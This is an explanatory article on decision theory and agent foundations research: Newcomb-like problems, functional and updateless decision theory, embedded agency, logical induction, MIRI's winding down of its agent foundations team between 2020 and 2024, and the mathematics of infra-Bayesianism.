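# Decision Theory and Agent Foundations Research Outside MIRI Since 2020

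## What MIRI's research programme had produced by 2020

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what it believes and wants. It dates back to Pascal and Bernoulli, and is studied mostly in philosophy, economics and statistics. Agent foundations is a much newer field that uses mathematics to study what it means for a system to believe, choose and pursue goals, especially when the system is part of the world it reasons about. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, sponsored research on both from about 2013. Its staff expected AI systems to surpass humans at general reasoning one day, and thought nobody could yet say, even in theory, what it would mean for such a system to reason and choose well.

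MIRI presented the programme in December 2014 in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), with six supporting papers. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out the whole programme. MIRI gave the paper that title in 2016 to distinguish it from a second agenda, on machine learning. The research team then began to split its time about equally between the two agendas, as MIRI announced in *New paper* (2016). The discussion below covers the older agenda.

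### Newcomb's problem and three ways to choose

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents a version in which an agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind. She has already made her prediction and left. Should the agent take both boxes, or only box B?

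Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks each act by how good an outcome one would expect on learning that one had done it. Someone who learns that they took only box B has a 99% chance of the $1 million, for an expected payoff of $990,000. Someone who learns that they took both boxes has a 1% chance of the $1 million plus a guaranteed $1,000, for an expected payoff of $11,000. EDT therefore recommends taking only box B.

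Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act only by what it causes. Let q be the probability that box B is already full. Nothing the agent does now can change q, so box B alone is worth $1,000,000q and both boxes are worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. CDT therefore recommends taking both. But the predictor has usually foreseen this reasoning and left box B empty, so the CDT agent gets only $1,000. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) nevertheless called CDT the current standard in decision theory and computer science.

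The reason is a class of problems in which EDT does badly. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but that a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping the cancer $1,000,000. The CDT agent smokes. The EDT agent abstains, since smoking would be bad news about the lesion, and gives up $1,000 for no protection at all. (Some refined versions of EDT do smoke, but they also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.)

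In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) showed how the same weakness lets someone extract money from an EDT agent. The agent, an investing program, thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the program perfectly finds out whether the scandal is coming. She writes to ask for $100 million in exactly two cases: there is no scandal and she predicts payment, or there is a scandal and she predicts refusal. Once the letter has arrived, paying is evidence that there is no scandal and refusing is evidence that there is one, so the EDT agent pays, although the payment has no effect on the scandal. CDT agents can be extorted in a different way. Suppose the researcher can release a virus that will cost both sides at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. She releases it because she can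 predict that the CDT agent will pay once the virus is out.

Functional decision theory (FDT) was MIRI's own proposal. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that the agent and the predictor are related in a similar way, which they call subjunctive dependence, because the predictor's forecast comes from an accurate model of the agent's decision function. So when an FDT agent imagines taking both boxes, it also imagines that box B is empty, and it therefore takes only box B. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion contains no model of anybody's decision, so the agent imagines the same chance of cancer whether it smokes or not, and it therefore smokes.

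Defenders of CDT answer that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that one can build a problem to reward any rule, even one that picks the alphabetically first action. But Newcomb's predictor pays according to the act she foresees, however the agent arrives at it. They also argue that a CDT agent would sign a contract before the prediction binding her to take one box, but would refuse a contract never to smoke, so Newcomb's problem and the smoking problem differ by CDT's own standards. However, a causal decision theorist can agree that becoming a one-boxer in advance is profitable and still hold that, with the boxes on the table, leaving $1,000 behind is a mistake.

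FDT also has a central gap. The agent's function has only one output for a given input, so to weigh the others, the agent must suppose that a mathematical fact is different. There was no accepted account of how to do this. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), MIRI's survey of its research problems, still listed such "logical counterfactuals" among the major open questions.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma, copies and policies

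The same disagreement appears in game theory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Soares and Fallenstein use these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player earns one more by defecting, whatever the other does. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for every player where no player can gain by changing only their own. Here the only equilibrium is for both to defect, although both would prefer the outcome where both cooperate.

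Now suppose the players are two copies of one deterministic program, and both know it. A CDT agent assigns some fixed probability p to the other's cooperation, values cooperation at 2p and defection at 2p + 1, and defects. Its copy does the same, so each gets 1. EDT and FDT agents cooperate with their copies and get 2. Many decision theorists think defection is rational even here. Soares and Fallenstein considered it a defect in CDT, and pointed out that the copy need not be exact. Against an opponent who makes the same choice as the agent 90% of the time, agents who cooperate average 1.8 and those who defect average 1.2. One case they had in mind was an AI system dealing with its own programmers, who know its code well enough to guess what it will do.

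Problems like this, in which the outcome depends on a prediction of the agent as well as on the agent's action, are called Newcomb-like. Sometimes the prediction is about what the agent would have done in a situation that never arose. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a card game. Alice draws a high or a low card, with equal chances, and may show it to Bob. Bob, who reasons well about Alice, then states his honest probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws a low card, she would lose nothing by showing it and 25 cents by hiding it. But if she is the kind of player who shows low cards, Bob will infer that any hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high one. Showing low cards therefore costs her an average of 50 cents a game, compared with 25 cents if she never shows any card.

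Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, recommends hiding the card. A UDT agent picks the policy (a complete plan of responses to whatever it might observe) that would have looked best before it observed anything. UDT also does well in Newcomb's problem. Its weakness is that the agent's earlier self has to foresee every situation that could come up.

### Agents inside the world they reason about

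That weak point is part of a wider problem that Demski and Garrabrant call embedded agency. Most formal models of a rational agent place it outside its environment, like someone playing a video game through a screen and buttons. Their chief example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, so it is in a sense larger than any world it considers. A real agent is part of its world, smaller than it, and made of the same stuff.

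Demski and Garrabrant sort the consequences into four topics: decision theory, models of the world, delegation to successors, and keeping an agent's parts from working against the whole. They insist that the four are aspects of one puzzle.

The standard illustration in decision theory is a simple one. An agent that wants money and knows its own source code can take $5 or $10. Its program looks for proofs about how much each choice would yield, takes the $5 if it can prove that the $5 yields more, and otherwise takes the $10. Suppose it found a proof that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields $0. It would take the $5, and the statement it had proved would then be true, because it never takes the $10 and in logic a false premise implies anything. Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, shows that such a proof does exist, so the agent always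 takes the $5 if it has enough time to search.

The problem remains when the agent reasons with probabilities. If it is certain that it will not take the $10, it gives that act probability zero, and its expected payoff conditional on the act is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. One remedy is to make the agent act at random occasionally, so that it can learn from experience what each act leads to. But it then learns only what happens when it acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read his character. A single random theft might go unforeseen and unpunished, but a settled disposition to steal would lose him the job. Random thefts would therefore mislead him about the consequences of being disposed to steal.

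### Realizability

An agent smaller than its world also loses most of the guarantees of Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, gives each a prior probability, and shifts probability towards those that best predicted its observations. Proofs that the learner will do well normally assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is on the list with a probability above zero. This assumption makes it possible to compare the learner with an agent that knew the true environment from the start.

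Even if none of the learner's hypotheses is true, its total logarithmic prediction loss exceeds that of any hypothesis h by at most log(1/π(h)), where π(h) is the prior probability of h. For a hypothesis with a prior of one in a thousand, the difference is at most about ten bits, however long the learning goes on. But Demski and Garrabrant warn that without a true hypothesis, the learner's beliefs may swing back and forth forever, its probabilities may be badly calibrated, and it may get causal structure wrong. Good predictions also don't guarantee good actions, and the known optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume realizability, meaning that one of the hypotheses is true.

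For an embedded agent, the assumption fails almost by definition, because an exact model of the world would have to include an exact model of the agent, as big as the agent itself, plus everything else. Predicting other reasoners is harder still, since two programs that each try to predict the other by running it will never finish. A Nash equilibrium avoids this problem, as when both players in rock-paper-scissors choose each move with probability one third, but it assumes that the players already have a correct model of one another. In 2015 Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano found a way for agents to include such a model among their hypotheses, but it requires unlimited computing power.

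### Uncertainty about mathematics

Assuming unlimited computing power also hides the problem of how to assign probabilities to mathematical facts one has not yet worked out. In probability theory, if A implies B, then B is at least as likely as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. Someone who has not calculated the digit cannot follow this rule, and ordinary probability theory offers no alternative.

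In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues supplied a replacement, which is the programme's strongest mathematical result. They treat the probability of a sentence as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited loss, counting only traders whose strategies a program can generate in polynomial time (that is, reasonably fast). If the late digits of π are hard to predict, for instance, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents as n grows, because a trader could exploit any other price. They gave a computable algorithm that meets this criterion, and proved that any logical inductor becomes logically consistent in the limit, picks up patterns among mathematical statements well before it can prove them, and holds accurate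 beliefs about its own beliefs without running into the liar paradox. However, the algorithm is far too slow to be practical, and nobody can compute how long its beliefs take to become good. It cannot direct its effort towards a question that matters for a decision, or credit a new theory with explaining old evidence. It is also not guaranteed to give sensible answers about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true, which FDT and the agent with the $10 needed.

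### Trust in a successor

MIRI used the term "Vingean reflection" for an agent's reasoning about a more capable successor, which could be an improved version of itself or a better machine that it builds. If the agent could predict all the successor's decisions, it would not need the successor, so it has to rely on the successor without checking each decision in advance.

If an agent trusts its future self because it trusts everything its own reasoning can prove, Löb's theorem again makes its beliefs inconsistent. If it trusts its future self for no reason, it may put off a task forever, confident each day that it will do the work tomorrow. By 2019 the positive results covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that seek only an outcome above some threshold. UDT fits badly here as well, because the smaller, earlier self must choose among all possible plans of response, which far outnumber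 the possible actions.

A person who builds an AI system is in the position of the weaker agent, and she also cannot write down exactly what she wants. This part of the theory is closest to AI safety as people usually understand it.

### Why MIRI thought this bore on AI safety

The original argument was about the limits of testing. Soares and Fallenstein described a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, that was meant to make an oscillator. It instead turned the tracks of its circuit board into a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant would not have revealed this solution. They argued that a system more intelligent than its designers would find stranger solutions, and that its mistakes could be catastrophic. They concluded that no amount of testing would be enough without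 a formal understanding of what problem the system was solving and why it should be expected to succeed.

Soares and Fallenstein used chess to illustrate the kind of theoretical understanding they wanted. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play the game. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution that used backtracking to search a tree of possible moves. No machine could search the full tree, but later programmers now had an ideal to approximate. MIRI wanted a similar understanding of general intelligence, and wanted it early, because it would be risky to leave the work to an AI system that nobody yet had grounds to trust. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that application has come before theory in many fields, but argued that certain insights have to come first when lives are at stake.

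Demski and Garrabrant made a more modest case five years later. They thought that the basic concepts of agency were confused, that developers would be in a bad position if they built powerful systems with them, and that ordinary AI research alone was unlikely to clear up the confusion. They did not expect an AI system to do harm because it was "bad at counterfactuals", and they did not directly link most of their problems to any particular failure. They left others to make the longer argument about which insights AI developers would need. They compared their work to science and most other alignment research to engineering. The comparison is fair, but it makes the programme hard to judge from outside. Outsiders cannot fault it for failing to deliver a particular safeguard when none was promised, and it is equally hard for them to say when the research has gone on long enough.

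## How MIRI ended the work between 2020 and 2024

MIRI withdrew from agent foundations gradually, between December 2020 and June 2024. In 2020 it gave up on a different project, begun in 2017, while its agent foundations team carried on for another three and a half years. Accounts of the period often begin by wrongly describing the 2020 decision as an admission that agent foundations had failed.

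### The project that failed in 2020

MIRI (2017) told its donors that it was starting to explore new research directions while continuing its work on agent foundations. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) described the new work, the most ambitious part of which was a search for a new way to build optimizers. Most current AI systems learn by gradient descent, in which a program makes many small changes to a model's internal numbers, each meant to slightly reduce its errors. The resulting systems can be very capable but are hard to understand. Soares wanted an equally general method that produced systems people could understand and align from the start. He did not expect it to rival ordinary machine learning in speed or cost.

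MIRI's staff also wrote software to test their intuitions about particular alignment problems, much of it in the programming language Haskell. Good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to this work, whereas only an unusual kind of mathematician had been able to speed up the earlier research. MIRI kept the technical details of the new work secret.

People understandably confused the two projects. Soares described the new work as closely connected to agent foundations, and told readers who were not excited by logical induction or functional decision theory that they probably would not like it either. Both projects aimed at what MIRI called deconfusion, which means learning to think about a subject without constantly lapsing into nonsense. While working mainly on the new project, Soares found a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, which concerns trust in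 a successor. The secrecy probably added to the confusion, since outsiders could read the papers on agent foundations but not the research that had failed.

In December 2020, Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the 2017 project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know why it had failed. MIRI might have approached it badly, the problem might be too hard, or the underlying theory might be wrong.

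He was more certain that progress had been too slow. He thought the whole field was working to a deadline, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as a person at most intellectual work), and that researchers moving too slowly to meet it should give up and try something else. Some staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue the project, and some moved on to other experiments. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) again named the directions from the 2018 update as the ones the staff were cutting back.

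In the same announcement, MIRI named two pieces of agent foundations research, Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism, as its most interesting public work of the year. In Cartesian frames, Scott Garrabrant dropped the usual assumption that a fixed agent exchanges signals with a fixed environment, and treated the boundary between them as a matter of how one divides up a situation. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the true environment. MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole.

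### A team that MIRI kept but did not expand

Over the next two years MIRI's leaders looked for a more promising plan, talked to other people working on risks from AI, and wrote up their bleak views. Late in 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he could see no way out through hard work alone. The agent foundations team stayed the same size during 2021 and 2022, and MIRI later acknowledged that it had not tried to expand it.

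From 2017 to 2020, MIRI had prioritized the engineering-heavy project over agent foundations. MIRI (2024) wrote that it began to scale back its "alignment research program" in late 2020 and 2021, but did not distinguish the project it had given up on from the team it had kept.

MIRI had enough money to go on paying a small team of theorists if its leaders had wanted to. In December 2020 it called its funding situation good and ran no winter fundraiser (MIRI, 2020). That year it had received $4.38 million from the large charitable funder Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from other donors. At the end of 2024, when the agent foundations team had already gone, MIRI expected to have $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, although it had not held a formal fundraiser since 2019. The money lasted partly because MIRI had cut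 back its research ambitions.

### Policy comes first

In 2023 MIRI's leaders changed their minds about what its main work should be. OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some staff had expected, and made it seem more plausible that AGI would need few further advances. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers that autumn, the median forecast for AGI was 9 years away and the mean was 14.6. The majority said less than ten years, but one person said 52.

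Meanwhile the public and politicians were taking warnings of human extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. In March 2023 *Time* magazine published an article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, and it was the most visited page on the magazine's website for a week.

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, set out the resulting strategy in January 2024. MIRI would work for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI systems smarter than humans, and would support that aim by explaining the danger to a broad audience. Research would continue, but probably at a lower priority. Bourgon thought it very unlikely that alignment researchers would make progress quickly enough to prevent extinction unless governments gave them more time.

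This argument is about a lack of time, which a successful halt would address. But Bourgon reported in a footnote that Soares and Yudkowsky held a more radical view, that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at all at its current level of cognitive ability. They thought people should first become more intelligent, for instance by uploading their minds to computers, and then leave alignment to those smarter people. That sounds more like doubt about present researchers' ability to solve the problem than about the time they have. Bourgon added that people at MIRI differed in how much hope they had.

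Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, dissented in another footnote. She agreed that MIRI could contribute to a push for regulation in the short term, but thought it had more to offer through research in the medium to long term. She wanted more empirical researchers and more technical work that would help regulators, for example on safety standards. She also suggested using MIRI's experience with agent foundations to produce theoretical frameworks that would help regulators, but did not argue for continuing agent foundations as it was.

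For several months MIRI's public position was that its existing research would continue. Stewart (2024) wrote in *April 2024 Newsletter* that MIRI was still supporting various technical research programmes. He also announced a new team under Thiergart to work on the technical side of AI regulation. MIRI hoped the team would have five to eight members by the end of the year. But MIRI was already discussing the future of the agent foundations team. Abram Demski recalled in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the decision process took up much of his research time in the first half of 2024.

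MIRI also closed another technical project that spring, the Visible Thoughts Project, as Harlan Stewart (2024) reported in *MIRI's May 2024 Newsletter*. The project, for which MIRI had offered a bounty of more than $1 million in 2021, was meant to produce data for training AI models to reveal more of their inner workings. Later in May, Duleba (2024) confirmed in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that MIRI now put policy, communications and research on governance ahead of technical alignment research.

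### The parting in June 2024

In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it within MIRI. As AI capabilities advanced, they became increasingly pessimistic about this type of work producing significant results "within the relevant timeframes" and turned to other priorities.

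MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus. They had also considered fiscal sponsorship, which would have made the team an independent group with its own restricted funding, under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella. The research group AI Impacts already had such an arrangement. The leaders decided against both, explaining only that parting ways made the most sense. They praised the team for "some stellar work over the years" and for a true attempt at a crucial problem.

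Demski wrote more bluntly in August that MIRI had "eliminated" the team as part of its change of strategy. He had been unemployed for a little over a month and had not yet secured funding. Several people inside and outside MIRI had nevertheless advised him to continue roughly the same research, which suggests they did not think it was pointless.

A reader who commented on the newsletter on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the field's work appears, was surprised that MIRI had refused fiscal sponsorship. The reader argued that a pause in AI development is valuable because of what people do with the extra time, and asked why MIRI would not sponsor research on problems that it thought somebody had to solve. A member of MIRI's staff replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders did not have "enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations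 in particular" to keep supporting it themselves. The staff member still considered the existence of the work net-positive. The leaders' lack of hope could mean that they thought the work unimportant, too hard or too late.

Another commenter had drafted an open letter against the decision, arguing that the field should be ready to take advantage of a period when AI systems could help with the research. After talking to the team, the commenter concluded that an independent organization would be healthier, because the researchers could raise their own money and set their own agenda without depending on an employer that had little hope for their work.

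In December 2024, MIRI again cited slow progress, writing that alignment research, both its own and the wider field's, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". Communications staff at MIRI (2024) said that the institute still did some alignment research, though much less than before.

In 2025 a MIRI employee, speaking personally, judged the agent foundations team much more favorably. He called it a "slam dunk at the time" and said that it had produced a great deal of good research and that many of its ideas had become foundational to wider discussions of agency in AI. He was defending MIRI's record to potential donors and gave no examples, so his praise is weak evidence of the team's influence. But it does show that at least some people at MIRI still thought well of the work after it had ended.

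### Four explanations and what they predict

These statements show why MIRI's leaders stopped the work. But the leaders may have been wrong about the subject, and other people had their own reasons for leaving or staying. The decline of the work has at least four possible explanations.

In their announcements between 2020 and 2024, MIRI's leaders did not cite irrelevance to AI safety as a reason for ending the work. Some critics of the subject do think that even complete solutions to its problems would do little to make AI systems safe, especially systems trained by gradient descent.

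The work could instead be intractable, meaning that the answers would matter but the problems are too hard for present researchers and methods, however long they have. Soares named the difficulty of the domain as one possible cause of the failure in 2020, although he was talking about the other project. His and Yudkowsky's belief that humans should become more intelligent before they attempt alignment also suggests that the problems are too hard for present researchers.

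MIRI's official reason for ending the work was that it was too slow to produce enough before powerful AI arrived. Research can make real progress on important problems and still be too slow. The explanation depends on a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive, as well as on the quality of the research. The MIRI researcher who expected AGI in 52 years could be satisfied with a rate of progress that would seem hopeless to a colleague who expected it in five.

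Finally, the subject may have lost money, people or attention to other work, rather than being found to have no merit. MIRI's leaders turned much of their attention to policy and communications, and most of the organization's new posts were in those areas. In the wider field, other kinds of safety research could have had a similar effect by offering more jobs, larger grants or quicker results.

Each explanation leads to different expectations about what happened next:

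| | Who leaves? | Who pays? | Who takes it up outside? | Do results keep coming? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Irrelevant** | People whose main concern is AI safety; those who enjoy the mathematics stay | Safety funders stop even when they have money to spare; academic funders may continue | Mathematicians, philosophers and economists, but not people who build or test AI systems | Perhaps, but nobody can use them to make a system safer |
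| **Intractable** | The people who know the problems best, after years of trying | Funders lose interest once progress stops | Newcomers, who get stuck in the same places | Only on easy special cases; the central problems stay open |
| **Too slow** | People who expect AGI soon; those who expect it later stay | Funders who expect AGI later, or who hope for a pause or for help from AI systems | Academics, who are not working to the same deadline | Yes, at a steady rate |
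| **Crowded out** | People with better or safer jobs to go to, often reluctantly | Funders favour other fields, but the work revives wherever somebody pays for it | People with secure posts or independent money | Yes, in proportion to the people and money that remain |

More than one explanation may be true, and some of the evidence fits several of them. A steady flow of theorems on the central problems would be evidence that the work is tractable, but neither that nor interest from economists would show that it is relevant. A developer using a result to make an AI system safer would be strong evidence of relevance.

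The hardest explanations to tell apart are that the work was too slow and that other work crowded it out, because a funder who thinks a subject is too slow will also move money elsewhere. The best way to distinguish them is to look at what would bring people back. People who left because the work was too slow should return if they come to expect AGI later or if research speeds up, whereas a new grant or a secure job should be enough for those who were crowded out, even if their AGI forecasts stay the same.

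## Infra-Bayesianism, 2020–2022: beliefs as sets of probabilities

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how to form beliefs and make choices in a world too complicated to describe in full. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, began publishing it in August 2020 with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. Kosoy came up with nearly all the ideas and theorems, and Appel filled out the proofs and wrote everything up. Daniel Filan (2021), who interviewed Kosoy on his podcast, said she was a research associate at MIRI and had spent more than 15 years in software engineering.

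The posts are hard to read. One reader called them their favourite agent foundations work of 2020 but admitted to not understanding them. LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* page lists a March 2022 job advertisement for someone to help communicate the theory. Kosoy and Appel now advise newcomers to start with Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) instead, because their own notation is out of date.

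### How a Bayesian learner can lose something true

A simple case shows how a Bayesian learner can go wrong without realizability, when none of its hypotheses is true.

Suppose a learner watches a stream of bits in which every second bit is 0. The other bits come from a process too complex for it to model, and about half of them are 1s. The learner has only two hypotheses. Under the "zeros" hypothesis, every second bit is 0 and each of the others has a 1% chance of being 1. Under the "coin" hypothesis, every bit is a fair coin toss. The average logarithmic loss for each pair of bits is about 3.3 bits under the zeros hypothesis and 2 under the coin hypothesis. The learner therefore becomes nearly certain of the coin hypothesis and keeps giving even odds on bits that are always 0. It discards a true and useful regularity because the only hypothesis that included it was badly wrong about the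 other bits.

A longer list would fix this case, but no list works in every case. For any prior, there is a sequence whose next bit is 1 exactly when the prior gives 1 a probability below one half. On that sequence, a learner with that prior never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half.

Kosoy and Appel's remedy is to allow hypotheses that describe only part of the world. For example, "every second bit is 0" can be a hypothesis even though it leaves the other bits unspecified. Kosoy had already shown that a forecaster can learn properties of this kind from a countable list. Choosing actions is harder because the agent's actions affect what happens next. Kosoy and Appel pointed out that few results in reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards) did not assume realizability.

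### Credal sets and the maximin rule

A partial description of the world is compatible with many probability distributions. Infra-Bayesianism represents the description by the set of all these distributions. In the simplest case this is a credal set, which is convex (it contains every mixture of its members) and closed (it contains its own limits). The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which member is correct, meaning that it assigns no probabilities to the members.

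If C is a credal set and f is the reward as a function of what happens, the lower expectation of f is the smallest expected value that any member of C gives it:

E_C[f] = min over μ in C of E_μ[f]

The maximin rule is to choose the policy with the highest lower expectation. Suppose we know only that a coin's chance of landing heads is between 0.4 and 0.7. A ticket that pays $1 on heads has a lower expectation of 40 cents, and one that pays $1 on tails has a lower expectation of 30 cents. Together they have a lower expectation of $1, which is more than the 70-cent sum, because one of them is sure to pay. Ordinary expected values would add up exactly. Hedging can raise the lower expectation because the worst case for one bet need not be the worst case for the other.

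These ideas predate 2020. Isaac Levi used sets of probability functions to represent beliefs in 1980, and Peter Walley's 1991 book became a standard treatment of lower expectations, as Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for preferences that follow the maximin rule. Kosoy and Appel reached similar ideas before learning of the earlier work on imprecise probability. They claimed two innovations: extra information attached to each distribution, which lets an agent update without contradicting its earlier plans, and an extension from passive prediction to environments where the agent acts.

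### The update rule and what the offset stores

The need for the extra information comes out in a small game, adapted from one in the introduction. Someone tosses a fair coin, and the agent looks at it and says "heads" or "tails". The agent has Knightian uncertainty between two environments, Copy and Reverse, which pay these rewards:

| | Coin heads, says heads | Coin heads, says tails | Coin tails, says heads | Coin tails, says tails |
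|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Copy** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reverse** | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Before the toss, the agent compares complete plans. If the coin lands tails, saying tails is at least as good in both environments, so the only real question is what to say on heads. An agent that always says tails expects 0.5 in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse, and so is sure of at least 0.5. An agent that matches the coin expects 1 in Copy but only 0.3 in Reverse. The maximin plan is always to say tails. (The theory considers only plans without randomization, and treats any dice the agent might use as part of the environment.)

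Suppose the coin lands heads, and the agent conditions each environment's distribution separately by Bayes' rule, then applies maximin again. Saying heads yields 1 in Copy and 0.1 in Reverse, for a minimum of 0.1. Saying tails yields 0 in Copy and 1 in Reverse, for a minimum of 0. So the agent says heads and abandons its plan, even though the coin was equally likely to land heads in either environment and the result was therefore no evidence about which one it was in.

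Separate conditioning failed because it left out the rewards the agent would have earned on tails. Those rewards contributed 0.5 to the plan's expected value in Copy but only 0.25 in Reverse, which is why the agent could accept a low reward on heads in Copy.

Kosoy and Appel keep track of this by replacing each probability distribution with an affine measure, or a-measure. This is a pair (λμ, b), in which μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale factor of at least zero, and b is an offset, also at least zero. It gives a reward function f the value λE_μ[f] + b. Now let L equal 1 on the histories that fit an observation and 0 on all the others, and let g be the reward on each history under the agent's plan. Before rescaling, the update is:

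(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λE_μ[(1 − L)g])

The measure drops the histories that the observation rules out and is not scaled back up. The offset stores the expected reward from those histories.

In the game, both environments start with a scale of 1 and an offset of 0. After heads, each keeps half of its measure, and the offset rises to 0.5 for Copy and 0.25 for Reverse. Saying tails is now worth 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in Copy and 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 in Reverse. Saying heads is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in Copy and 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.3 in Reverse. These are the same four numbers as before the toss, so the agent still follows its plan and says tails.

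The scale factor matters when the distributions differ in how likely they made the observation. If one gave it a probability of 50% and another gave it 1%, conditioning them separately would erase that fiftyfold difference. But scaling alone would be worse, because a measure scaled down to 1% yields tiny values, so the minimum would usually fall on the distribution that the evidence counts against. The offset prevents this by adding back the expected value that other observations contributed under that distribution.

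An infradistribution is a closed, convex set of affine measures that includes every element that could never lower the minimum. Kosoy and Appel also normalize it so that constant rewards of 0 and 1 have the values 0 and 1. A credal set corresponds to the special case where every scale is 1 and every offset is 0. Kosoy and Appel proved that any two different infradistributions assign different values to some reward function, and that after an update, the agent ranks continuations the same way it would have ranked them in advance.

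Updating consistently in this way requires more information than a Bayesian update does, because the offset depends on the reward function and on what the agent would have done had it seen something else. Kosoy and Appel treat full knowledge of one's own policy as a theoretical ideal that real agents will not meet.

Some readers also asked why an agent that has seen heads should care what its earlier self thought about tails. One answer was that Bayes' rule can be seen as the update an earlier self would want a later one to make. Learning guarantees also describe how well an agent does as evaluated by its prior, so an algorithm designed to meet them should stay faithful to that prior. But an earlier self can have good reason to defer to a later one, for instance if the later one has had more time to calculate.

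In economics, Gilboa and Schmeidler studied closely related update rules in 1993. Their rules compare two acts by fixing what the agent would have received if the event had not happened, which is the role of g here. Kosoy and Appel's version stores the result in the belief itself, so an agent can keep updating through a long series of actions and observations. They used it to ask whether such an agent learns, a question taken from reinforcement learning.

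### Is the worst case too cautious?

A common objection is that sensible people don't make decisions based on the worst case. For example, the worst case might be a fatal stroke in the next few seconds, but that possibility doesn't help a person plan their afternoon.

An infra-Bayesian agent takes the worst case only within each hypothesis. It has an ordinary prior over the hypotheses and uses it to weight the average of their worst-case expected values. One hypothesis may put an upper limit on the risk of a stroke, and the agent can learn that this limit holds. Suppose the agent gives 95% to a hypothesis on which life goes on as normal and 5% to one on which anything may happen, including a meteor that kills everybody. The worst case of the second hypothesis is death whatever the agent does, so that hypothesis adds the same amount to the value of every policy and doesn't affect the agent's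 choice.

Hypotheses under which the agent can limit the damage do affect its choices. Kosoy and Appel nicknamed the process that picks the worst case "Murphy", and one reader asked whether the agent would burn up energy to stop Murphy from using it. It might, if it took seriously a hypothesis under which the possible harm grows with the energy available. Suppose that burning the energy lowers reward by 0.4 if the world is normal and raises the worst-case reward by 0.6 if the world is hostile. The agent then faces an ordinary trade-off between risks, and burns the energy only if it thinks the hostile hypothesis is more than 40% likely.

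The agent can also be too timid about betting. If it has no good model of an opponent who seems to play 1 slightly more often than 0, pure maximin may lead it never to bet on the opponent's moves. But if its prior includes a hypothesis that the opponent is somewhat predictable, it can bet occasionally and stop if it keeps losing.

Kosoy and Appel had the agent assume the worst case because they wanted lower bounds on how well it does, which assuming the best case doesn't provide. If the true environment has a property the agent can learn, then in the long run the agent does at least as well as the best policy could guarantee for someone who knew only that property.

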